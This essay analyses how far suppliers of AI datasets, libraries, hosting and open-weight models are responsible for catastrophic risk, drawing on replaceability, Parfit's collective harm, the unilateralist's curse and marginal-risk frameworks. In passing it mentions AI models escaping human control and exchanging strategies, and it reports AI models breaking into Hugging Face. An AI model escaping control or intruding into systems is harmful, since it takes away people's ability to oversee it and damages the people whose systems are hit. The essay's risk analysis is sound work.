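EleutherAI's remaining argument, about propaganda and spam, has the least to do with catastrophic risk. In the post, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop. People learned to live with doctored photographs, and nobody banned Photoshop or stopped researchers from studying image editing. EleutherAI thought that troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already doing more harm than language models. It also thought that a company could put its model behind a paid service and claim credit for safety while giving up almost nothing.

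OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 partly supports this. In 2019 the company initially withheld the full model for fear of misuse. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for about $20. He was introducing an essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and concluded that people can be right about a danger but wrong about when it will arrive.

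Withholding a model gains time, and it also keeps misuse more expensive for a while. Cottier estimated in 2022 that generating 150 million words would cost about $240 with BLOOM, an open model of roughly GPT-3's size, and about $4,000 through OpenAI's paid service. A capable graduate would need three months to set up BLOOM, but nobody would then monitor the output. For a big campaign, labour would cost more than computing. Cottier put a year of posts equal to 1% of Twitter at $250,000 for labour and $160,000 for computing.

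People have misused GPT-J. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained it further on posts from the forum 4chan and let bots post its output there. A year later a seller advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that was reportedly a version of GPT-J. Both were unpleasant, but neither was close to a catastrophe.

### Leahy's doubts and Trazzi's estimate

Leahy and another founder, Sid Black, left EleutherAI to run Conjecture, an alignment company that keeps its findings private by default. In a 2022 interview with Michaël Trazzi, Leahy said that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", but immediately added that he didn't think it was. He cited the interpretability papers that had used the model and the practical knowledge he had taken to Conjecture. He also said that EleutherAI had never meant to publish everything and had kept some discoveries to itself. He thought critics who blamed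 EleutherAI for drawing attention to large models were judging with hindsight, because the leading laboratories had understood GPT-3's importance very quickly.

Leahy was defending his own decision, but he does not support openness unconditionally. According to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, he is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

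In a comment below the interview, Trazzi tried to work out whether EleutherAI had done more good than harm. He measured each effect in units of the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as much harm as that paper did and +1 means enough good to cancel it. For each effect he gave a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value.

| Effect | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
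| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Harm from models that EleutherAI might release later | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in current kinds of AI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
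| Creating a place where the two groups could meet | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Trazzi's total** | **−1** | **3.275** |

He concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good". But the two releases in the table, the Pile and GPT-J, sum to between −0.8 and 0.1 by the same method, and nearly all of that range is net harm. The first four rows sum to between −1.9 and −0.025. The total is mostly positive only because of the last four rows, which are about people taking up alignment or learning more about it.

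Trazzi got his total by adding up the low ends and then the high ends, and admitted that probability doesn't work like this. Suppose each effect has a one-in-ten chance of falling below its range. If the effects are independent, the chance that all eight do so together is one in a hundred million. Some will turn out better than expected and others worse, and these surprises partly cancel, so an honest 80% range for the total has to be narrower than the one he gave. If the errors are also roughly bell-shaped, we can square half the width of each range, add the squares and take the square root:

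√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

The midpoint of the total is about 1.14, so the corrected range runs from about 0.3 to 2.0, and EleutherAI looks better than in Trazzi's version. But the effects are not independent. If the alignment work these people went on to do turned out to be useless, all four positive rows would shrink together. The more the effects rise and fall together, the closer the correct range is to Trazzi's original.

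The entries are a bigger problem than the addition. A professor who joined EleutherAI's chat server and began to take alignment seriously could count in two of the positive rows. There is also no row for people who learned their skills at EleutherAI and then went to build frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired away EleutherAI staff, some at three or four times their old pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

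It is also unclear how much of the benefit depended on publishing anything. Leahy thought that machine-learning researchers listened to EleutherAI because its members built models themselves, which they could have done without releasing them. But volunteers might not have worked for months on a model that nobody else would ever use. Trazzi asked whether, by then, the organisers could really have told everyone that the model would stay private after all. One reader replied that Trazzi had described well how people come to add to catastrophic risks.

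Trazzi's figure for the Pile is at least plausible. If GPT-3 brought the work of DeepMind and Google forward by six months, as Cottier guesses, and if harm is proportional to time lost, then −0.4 to −0.1 corresponds to a loss of two and a half weeks to two and a half months. That is close to the time the Pile probably saved a company like Meta or Anthropic.

Releasing GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B looks like a reasonable decision even in hindsight. The models were well behind the frontier, and outsiders learned things from them that they could not have learned from GPT-3. The Pile is harder to defend, because companies with far more computing power than EleutherAI could train on it too. The 2021 post often treated as EleutherAI's case for openness is about releasing a model and does not discuss the dataset.

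### Why EleutherAI stopped building ever larger models

When EleutherAI became a non-profit institute, it explained that it had trained large models because researchers needed hands-on access to them and nobody else was providing it. Now that others were, its members could get on with the research they had wanted the models for. Its reason for stopping was not that it had come to think its releases were dangerous.

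EleutherAI could not have afforded to keep building the largest open models anyway. Its annual budget in early 2025 was under $3 million. DeepSeek startled the industry by claiming to have trained its chatbot for only about $6 million, but even that was twice EleutherAI's budget. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that others with far larger budgets were now building the biggest open models. She had also turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its non-profit status.

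The institute now studies how models learn and how to test them. Its safety researchers look at deception, flattery and whether models notice that they are being tested. As a safeguard, they have also studied filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. EleutherAI also runs a programme with the research group FAR.AI on making open-weight models safer during their initial training. It has not given up training its own models. When it announced the institute on Reddit, Biderman (posting as StellaAthena) told a reader that it had not stopped working on large language models. Her colleague Eric Hallahan added that EleutherAI would keep training them whenever there was a clear research case.

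## Does a supplier make a difference if someone else would supply the same thing?

EleutherAI defended its models partly by arguing that other people could build them too. Makers of datasets and libraries can use the same defence, and so can arms dealers. Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) treats it as a serious philosophical problem. Most people are reluctant to accept "if I don't do it, someone else will" as an excuse, but Glover points out that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

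For a supplier, the argument goes like this:

1. A supplier adds to catastrophic risk only to the extent that the world would have been safer without its dataset, library, model or hosting.
2. If it had supplied nothing, someone else would soon have supplied something about as useful.
3. The world would then have been hardly any safer.
4. So the supplier adds hardly anything to catastrophic risk.

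Whether someone else would soon have supplied something about as useful is a question of fact, and the answer varies from one supply to the next. If the substitute would have arrived two years later, or only experts could have used it, the original supplier still bears considerable responsibility.

The best-known version of this reasoning comes from career advice. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant for her job would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. The same applies to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company worsens climate change only if more carbon dioxide is released with her in the job than with her replacement in it. By this reasoning, the difference a dataset makes is what developers achieved with it minus what they would have achieved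 with the next best alternative.

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, apologised for oversimplifying replaceability. It had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. But subtracting what would have happened anyway only shows that the worker's true impact is smaller than it looks. To learn how much smaller, someone has to find out what would have happened without that worker, and the remaining harm can still be large even if it is half the original.

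### How many days does a supplier save?

For acceleration, we can do the subtraction in days:

**acceleration = time until a substitute appears × share of downstream progress that waits for it**

Suppose that without a certain dataset, a substitute would have taken six months to appear, and developers would have worked at 90% of their normal speed until then. They would have done about 164 days' worth of work in those 182 days, then continued at full speed, 18 days behind. So the dataset brought later models forward by about 18 days.

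These inputs are invented, and so are all the others in this table. Nobody has measured them for a real supplier.

| Supply | Time until a substitute appears | Share of progress that waits | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset that takes work to replace | 6 months | 10% | 18 days |
| Dataset with a near-equivalent on the way | 1 month | 10% | 3 days |
| Library with no rival | 12 months | 20% | 73 days |
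| Library with a rival already in use | 1 month | 20% | 6 days |
| Hosting platform | 2 weeks | 5% | Less than 1 day |

The share in the model measures how much progress would have waited for a replacement, which can differ from the supplier's share of the ingredients. Books3 made up at most 4.5% of LLaMA's training text, but it doesn't follow that 4.5% of Meta's progress would have waited for another collection of books. Meta could have trained on the rest and accepted a slightly worse model. But the lack of a few hundred lines of code that let processors exchange results could hold up an entire training run, even though that code contributes no text.

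For a library, the answer also depends on whether we imagine that it never existed or that it disappears today. Losing PyTorch now would be far more disruptive than never having had it, but to estimate how much it has accelerated AI so far, we have to compare today's world with one that never had it.

The hosting platform's figure is tiny because the model covers frontier development, and a frontier laboratory can send files to its own computers without Hugging Face. The spread of existing AI models depends much more on hosting. If 80% of that spread would have stopped for two weeks, the average delay is about 11 days. Even this may be too low, because the substitute might be scattered personal websites and file-sharing links, where experts could still find the models they wanted but some amateurs never would.

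The model is also sensitive to long delays, even unlikely ones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a substitute for the dataset would have appeared after a month and a 10% chance that none would have appeared for five years. The most likely delay is a month, which gives three days of acceleration. But the average delay is 210 days, which gives 21 days, most of it from the unlikely case. A supplier who is fairly sure someone else would have done the work can still be responsible, on average, for several weeks of acceleration.

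Supplying something also has what 80,000 Hours calls ripple effects, because people who don't have to build the substitute can build something else. If the Pile spared another group of volunteers a year of collecting text, they may have spent that year on a better training library. The Pile would then have accelerated AI in a way that the formula leaves out. A free dataset could also slow AI, if it is good enough to discourage someone from making a much better one.

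### The benefits shrink too

Suppliers usually mention the benefits of a release, but the replaceability argument applies to benefits as well as harms. If somebody else would have published a similar model a few months later, safety researchers would also have had one a few months later. A supplier that dismisses every misuse as something that would have happened anyway therefore can't take credit for every paper that used its model.

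Suppose a release leads directly to 100 units of harm and 40 units of good, and a substitute would have led to 90% of both. The supplier has then added ten units of harm and four of good, so the release still does more harm than good, but by six units rather than 60. Replaceability never turns a bad release into a good one as long as it reduces the supplier's added harm and added good by the same proportion.

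The best reply is that a substitute would replace more of the harm than of the good. EleutherAI cited OpenAI's estimate that its lead over anyone replicating its work was at most about six months. Safety researchers with little money could not build a replica, so without a public model they might have waited for years. If a substitute would have led to 90% of the harm but only 25% of the good, a release that leads to 100 units of harm and 40 of good adds only ten units of harm and 30 of good, and the supplier was right to go ahead.

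The reply holds when the danger comes from rich developers and the benefit goes to poor researchers, as with GPT-3, since DeepMind had a model with similar abilities long before any university did. But somebody planning an attack with a laptop and a few thousand dollars can't train a large model either, so the reply fails when the danger comes from small groups. Without a public release, they would have to wait as long as the safety researchers. The reply also requires that the researchers need this particular release. Someone studying how models store facts in 2021 had few alternatives to GPT-J, whereas someone doing the same work now can choose from dozens of models, so one more adds little.

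A supplier might also claim to be better than its replacement. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Hugging Face could similarly claim that if it closed, a less careful platform would take its place. To be convincing, it would have to identify harms that it prevents and the replacement would not. A platform can also be worse than its replacement simply because it is more convenient.

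Even an equally careful replacement might harm different people. MacAskill thinks this matters for a wheat speculator, whose trades hurt people whom another speculator's trades would not have hurt, but matters less for the petrochemical engineer, because carbon dioxide affects everyone regardless of who emits it. Losing control of a very capable AI system would be more like the engineer's case, since the victims would be much the same whichever supplier had helped. Misuse is more like wheat speculation. If a criminal finds a model on one platform and would never have found it on another, that criminal's victims would have been unharmed without the first platform, even if the other platform would have served somebody else.

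### When every supplier has the same excuse

The calculation in days goes wrong when suppliers can substitute for one another. Suppose either C4 or the Pile would have been enough for every developer. If only one had been missing, developers would have used the other and lost no time, so the makers of each dataset can truthfully claim that they accelerated nothing. But if neither dataset had existed, developers might have been delayed by 18 days.

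In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made any difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit proposes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The man would also have lived if the two killers and a bystander had all acted differently, but this doesn't make the bystander a murderer. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

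When there are two datasets, the smallest group whose withdrawal would slow developers down is both makers together. This group is harder to identify when there are more suppliers. Suppose developers have five interchangeable libraries and would slow down only if they lost at least two. Any of the ten possible pairs of suppliers would then qualify as the smallest group, and there is no reason to blame one pair rather than another. Parfit ran into the same difficulty with his example of five people who stand on a platform to lift a hundred trapped miners, when the weight of four would have been enough.

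Parfit (1988) withdrew the proposal in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft. He now thought that we never need to appeal to what a group does together, and that it is enough to ask what each person had reason to believe when they acted. If holding back requires no sacrifice, anyone who sees the slightest chance that enough others will also hold back should do so, since it can't make things worse and might make them better. If it does require a sacrifice, someone who holds back alone makes things slightly worse, and what to do depends on what the others are likely to do.

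A supplier that withholds a dataset or other work while its rivals publish nearly always gives up some good, and may prevent no harm. That is a real defence for publishing, but it depends on the rivals publishing regardless. Parfit adds that if the two gunmen had agreed in advance to shoot, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because it made the other more likely to shoot. Suppliers who urge one another to publish are in a similar position, and can't then claim that the others would have published anyway.

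More often, each supplier makes a small difference rather than none. In Glover's example, listed as the Baked Bean Bandits in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers of their lunch by each taking one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all end up with nothing to eat. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Likewise, if 200 suppliers each bring frontier AI forward by one day, together they bring it forward by more than six months, even though each could call its one day negligible.

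Dividing the total equally works for the bandits because they all do the same thing, but it doesn't work in general. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects that a person's share of a total has no particular connection to the difference they made. In Parfit's first version of the mine rescue, a fifth rescuer could leave the other four to lift the miners and save ten more people somewhere else. Dividing the total equally would credit him with 20 lives for staying, so he would stay, and the ten would die needlessly. For the same reason, if 50 open tools went into a model, we can't assign 2% of the model to each.

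Parfit's example of a water cart is a better guide. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which then goes to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. While there is room in the cart, each pint gives every man a little more to drink. Once the cart is full, another pint spills. In 2020 few people outside the large companies had much text to train on, so a new collection was like a pint added to a half-empty cart. A new collection of ordinary web pages now does less for a laboratory that runs its own crawler, though it may still do a lot for a university.

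Some harms happen only when enough people contribute. Kagan asks whether buying one chicken causes any chickens to suffer, given that a shop doesn't adjust its order after every sale. His answer, as summarised in Richard Chappell's *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), is that if the shop orders N more chickens after every N sales, each buyer has a one-in-N chance of triggering an order for N chickens. On average, that comes to one chicken per buyer.

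Acceleration may work like this too. Suppose it matters only whether a dangerous capability arrives before a safeguard against it, and that the gap between the two dates is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ten-year range. Then an 18-day acceleration has an 18 in 3,650 chance, or about one in 200, of deciding which comes first. Both the ten years and the 18 days are invented figures. Parfit thought a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. By that standard, a supplier would be wrong to ignore a one-in-200 chance if the result might be a catastrophe.

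Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this kind of reply. A supply chain may have enough slack to absorb one purchase without anyone further up noticing. The chance that the purchase triggers an order is then much smaller than one in N. AI laboratories have slack too. If a laboratory is waiting three months for processors, getting its dataset two weeks early saves it no time.

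Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, studies outcomes that many people cause together but no single person seems to affect. She objects to Kagan that there may be no sharp threshold. For example, enough particles of soot will turn a clear sky grey, but perhaps no single particle does it. Chappell replies in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that either many of the contributions make very small differences or a few trigger large ones, and that the average effect is about the same either way. Slack is a more serious problem for suppliers, because days of delay can be measured but outsiders know very little about what a laboratory is waiting for. Nefsky also argues that people can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, which would make calculating that difference less important for judging a supplier's responsibility.

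### The most optimistic supplier decides

So far the question has been what happens if a supplier holds back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines how often somebody in a group will fail to hold back, when everyone wants what is best for all and can act alone, but sometimes misjudges the consequences. The action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

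Suppose ten suppliers could each release a model that would in fact be harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one of them releases the model is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Even though each supplier is right nine times out of ten, the group gets it wrong about two times out of three. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, each person has about a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful project, and a group of four has about a 50% chance of making that mistake.

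The 65% figure assumes that one supplier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But real suppliers read the same papers and run many of the same safety tests. If all ten relied entirely on the same test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be only 10%. If they relied on that test half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 38%. The calculation also assumes good intentions. A company that expects to make money from a release may be more likely to believe it is safe. If this raises each supplier's chance of error to 20%, the chance of a harmful release rises to 89%, again assuming independent mistakes.

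The replaceability argument seems strongest before any of the ten suppliers has judged whether to release the model. At that point, if one promises never to release it, there is still a 61% chance that one of the other nine will, so the promise reduces the risk by only four percentage points. But in about 60% of the cases where the harmful release happens, only one supplier misjudged it and no other was going to release the model. That supplier could have prevented the release by holding back, at least until another changed its mind.

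If a supplier's peers have all examined the same release and decided against it, the supplier loses much of the excuse that someone else would supply it anyway. Their refusals are evidence that the release is dangerous and that no one else will supply a substitute.

Peers' judgments can be strong evidence that a release is harmful. Suppose a supplier and three peers are each right nine times out of ten, judge independently, and start with even odds that a release is harmful. If the supplier judges it safe and all three peers judge it harmful, the odds are 81 to 1 that it is harmful. The supplier may have information that its peers lack, but it should be able to say what that information is.

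However, a company may keep a model private without having judged it dangerous. Google and DeepMind had commercial reasons to keep their large language models private, so EleutherAI could learn little about the danger from that decision. A supplier has to ask its peers for their reasons, or at least work out which of them considered the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. The simplest way to follow it is to share information and talk, but this may be impossible if the information is dangerous, and people may still disagree afterwards. Alternatively, each person can demand a bigger expected benefit before acting, as a careful bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth because the winner is usually the person who overestimated it most. Someone who is the only person able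 to act should go ahead whenever the expected benefit is above zero. In one of their examples, where the typical error is one unit, each member of a group of two should require an estimate of at least 0.54 units, and each member of a group of four should require a full unit.

The reverse of the unilateralist's curse occurs when any one member of a group can block an action, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group blocks too much. Suppliers are seldom in this position, because one organisation that refuses to publish can't stop the others from publishing.

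Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he considered future AI an example of all three. A dataset maker can rely on some later checks, since a developer still has to train a model and can test it before release. Someone who publishes the weights of a finished model can rely on far fewer, because the next person to receive them may be the user.

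*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support a rule against acting alone, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding this. Many discoveries and reforms began with somebody whom most people thought wrong. This is a good reason not to apply the rule to every dataset or library, but a weaker reason to ignore it where the possible harm is catastrophic, because we could not have a historical record of a unilateral act that ended civilisation.

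### Does one supplier's restraint influence the others?

The calculations above treat each supplier's decision as separate, but people copy one another. An act that seems to make no difference may make one by influencing others, and Glover called such effects "spirals", according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that doing something harmful may encourage other people to do the same.

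Even a small influence on other suppliers can change the result. If one of the ten suppliers holds back and this lowers the other nine's chance of a mistaken release from 10% to 8% each, the overall chance falls from 65% to 53%, about three times the reduction from the supplier's restraint alone. But if holding back annoys the others and raises their chance to 12% each, the overall chance rises from 65% to 68%.

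When one supplier holds back, others sometimes do the same and sometimes publish because they object to the secrecy. In 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student, trained his own copy of GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, partly out of respect for OpenAI's attempt to be careful. Two recent graduates of Brown University released a copy that August anyway. The next year, Leahy and others founded EleutherAI because OpenAI had kept GPT-3 to itself. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case with the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, objected to the secrecy itself, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

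Restraint is probably more persuasive when a supplier explains it and gives researchers another way to do their work. Suppliers can also decide together to hold back. In 1984 Parfit argued that someone who does the best they can, given what everyone else is doing, may still fail to do what they ought if they could have persuaded the whole group to do something better. In the example of the ten suppliers, one that quietly holds back reduces the chance of a harmful release by four percentage points. If it could persuade the other nine to hold back as well, the chance would fall by all 65 points.

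## How much risk does an open release add, and compared with what?

In the example of the ten suppliers, the release was harmful by assumption, but a real supplier has to estimate how much harm its release would make possible beyond what people can already do. A model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if a search engine finds the same facts in a minute, but one that works out why an amateur's experiment keeps failing may add much more. The risk that a release adds relative to a baseline is its marginal risk, which can be large or small depending on the baseline chosen.

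### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The best-known method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Two of the 25 authors worked at EleutherAI, one at Hugging Face and one at Meta, so some suppliers helped to design the test that people now apply to them. They borrowed it from threat modelling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. One of their examples is an attacker who uses AI to search software for weaknesses:

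1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or governments, and they want flaws that let them into other people's systems.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. They also had automatic tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks.
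3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies put several layers of protection around their systems, run the same search tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this. A closed provider can watch its users, but it would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a programmer doing the same.
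5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They can use AI too, for instance to make fuzzers cover more of a program, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker has.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, would invest in using them, and would not lose ground dramatically as models improved.

They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind. The same steps led them to the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop.

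The cybersecurity answer now needs revising at steps 4 and 6. At step 4, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that AI can do more than help a hacker look for bugs. Those models were closed, but an open-weight model of the same strength would give that ability to anyone with enough hardware, so this revision makes open weights look worse. The revision to step 6 makes them look better, because defenders don't always have the best tools, and Hugging Face had to fall back on open-weight models to investigate the breach.

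Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six, though they stressed that these studies might still be right. AI Snake Oil's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a plainer account of the same work, calls a study from MIT a "cautionary tale" because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with a web search. On biological attacks, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not give people significantly more of the necessary information than the internet did. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. Models have improved enormously since then, so those results are a weak guide to current models.

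An incomplete study does not show that the added risk is small. If researchers never compared a model with a search engine, we don't know whether the model adds no risk or a great deal. A supplier that publishes unless somebody proves harm will release the model despite this uncertainty, even though it can't take the weights back if the proof comes later.

The framework's designers acknowledge other gaps. It doesn't weigh added risk against added benefit, and it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of. It also leaves out AI takeover scenarios, so a supplier could complete all six steps and learn nothing about loss of control.

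### The same release against four baselines

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of amateurs who attempt some dangerous laboratory procedure succeed with only the internet, and 4% succeed with the best open-weight model already available. A company is about to release a better open-weight model, and 4.5% would succeed with it. The best closed model is better still, but its provider blocks most dangerous requests.

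| Baseline | Success rate without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 1% | 3.5 percentage points |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 2% | 2.5 points |
| The best existing open-weight model | 4% | 0.5 points |
| A closed model whose safeguards have failed | 5% | Nothing |

The company can truthfully claim that its model adds half a percentage point to the chance of success compared with the existing open-weight model, while a critic can truthfully claim that it makes success four and a half times as likely as it was before AI. If every amateur could easily download the existing model, only that half a point depends on the company's decision, but the decision matters more if few of them know about the existing model.

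*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two of these comparisons. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. In the example, 18 releases that each add half a percentage point would raise the success rate from 1% to 10%.

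There are practical reasons to measure risk against a baseline. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can calculate a model's total risk with much confidence, but evaluators can compare two models by giving them the same test. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety policies most useful for risks where a new model is more than a substitute for existing tools. Comparing a model with a competitor's is much less common. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

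AI companies have nonetheless written such comparisons into their policies. Of the 13 organisations that had published a safety policy by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models, some only by implication. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. In its policy at the time, Anthropic gave itself similar permission, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk, and promised to press the American government to act. Two years earlier, Anthropic had reserved such a step for an "extreme emergency".

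Microsoft's policy specifically included open-weight models among the tools already available. An open release can therefore add risk by giving the developer of a closed model a reason to protect it less, even if that model shares none of the release's code or data. The six steps don't cover this effect.

Meta's policy went furthest, treating a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two models each made the same attack possible, neither would count as critical, just as each of Parfit's two gunmen could say that the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the rule in practice.

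They doubt that a company can safely reduce its safeguards to a competitor's level. For this to be safe, attackers would have to know about the competitor's riskier model and be able to switch to it easily. The two models would also have to be no more useful together than separately, which is unlikely if one is strong where the other is weak. And the company would have to judge a competitor's model from outside, when it has difficulty judging its own. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections while it was still determining whether the model needed them.

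The same doubts apply when a supplier defends an open-weight model as no worse than one already available. If a famous company publishes a model no better than an obscure one, some people who had never heard of the obscure model will find the famous company's. Making a model easier to install could have the same effect.

Loss of control is even harder to assess by comparing a model with its competitors. A terrorist can partly substitute one model for another, but one model that might escape human control does not stop a second from escaping. Williams and colleagues note that two models with a 1% chance each would roughly double the risk, and that escaped models might exchange code and strategies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who are from the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models, leave loss of control out of their *Frontier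 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than a closed release would. That lack of evidence is a reason to leave the question open, but it does not justify assuming that the added risk is zero.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose ten developers each release a model every month, and each release raises the total risk by 1%. After a month the risk has risen by about 10%. After a year, with 120 releases, it is 3.3 times as high as at the start:

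1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3

A developer can satisfy a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If a policy forbids any release that raises the risk by more than 5%, a company whose new model would raise it by 15% can publish two weaker versions first. Each of the three releases then stays within the limit, but together they add as much risk as a single release would have.

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable, although one of the two organisations behind their framework publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. They recommend that developers regularly check whether the accumulated change calls for a stricter threshold. A fixed pre-AI baseline would serve the same purpose, because it doesn't change when somebody publishes a model.

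The factor of 3.3 holds only if every release adds to the risk from all the others. If ten developers publish nearly the same model in the same month, an attacker needs only one, and the other nine add almost nothing. The risk then rises by 1% a month rather than 10%, or about 13% in a year. Real models overlap a good deal without being identical, so the risk after a year is probably between 1.13 and 3.3 times its starting level. Defences also improve. If defenders could cut the risk by about 9.5% every month, they would offset all ten releases even if the models did not overlap at all.

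But when several developers could cause the same catastrophe, each one can add little risk because the others have already made the total high. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 20% chance of causing it. The first two together create a 36% risk, and the third raises this to 49%, adding 13 percentage points. If each has an 80% chance instead, the first two create a 96% risk and the third raises it to 99%, adding only three points. In that case the third developer is right that stopping alone would achieve little, but if all three stopped, they would remove the entire 99% risk.

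These figures apply only if the developers' risks are independent. If they all rely on the same safety technique, like the suppliers who relied on the same test, a third developer may add almost no risk. But competition from it may also lead the first two to take more chances.

Many people who build powerful AI would reject the whole calculation because they believe their participation makes a good outcome more likely. EleutherAI partly defended its models this way. If a developer is right about this, its marginal risk is negative and the compounding objection doesn't apply. But the developer then has to show a benefit large enough to outweigh the risk, which is much harder than showing the risk is small.

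A post-AI baseline is still the right one for a single supplier that can't influence anybody else, because the other models will exist whatever it does. A regulator, or suppliers acting together, would also need the pre-AI figure to decide how much risk to accept overall. For example, one more abliterated model adds almost no risk to a hosting platform that already lists thousands, but the same was true of nearly all of those models when they were uploaded. Judging each upload only against what is already available can therefore miss the risk they add together.

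### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight releases mostly cause proliferation rather than acceleration, because a closed model usually has the same capabilities some months earlier.

Researchers measure the delay by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index that combines several difficult tests. In June 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60 by then.

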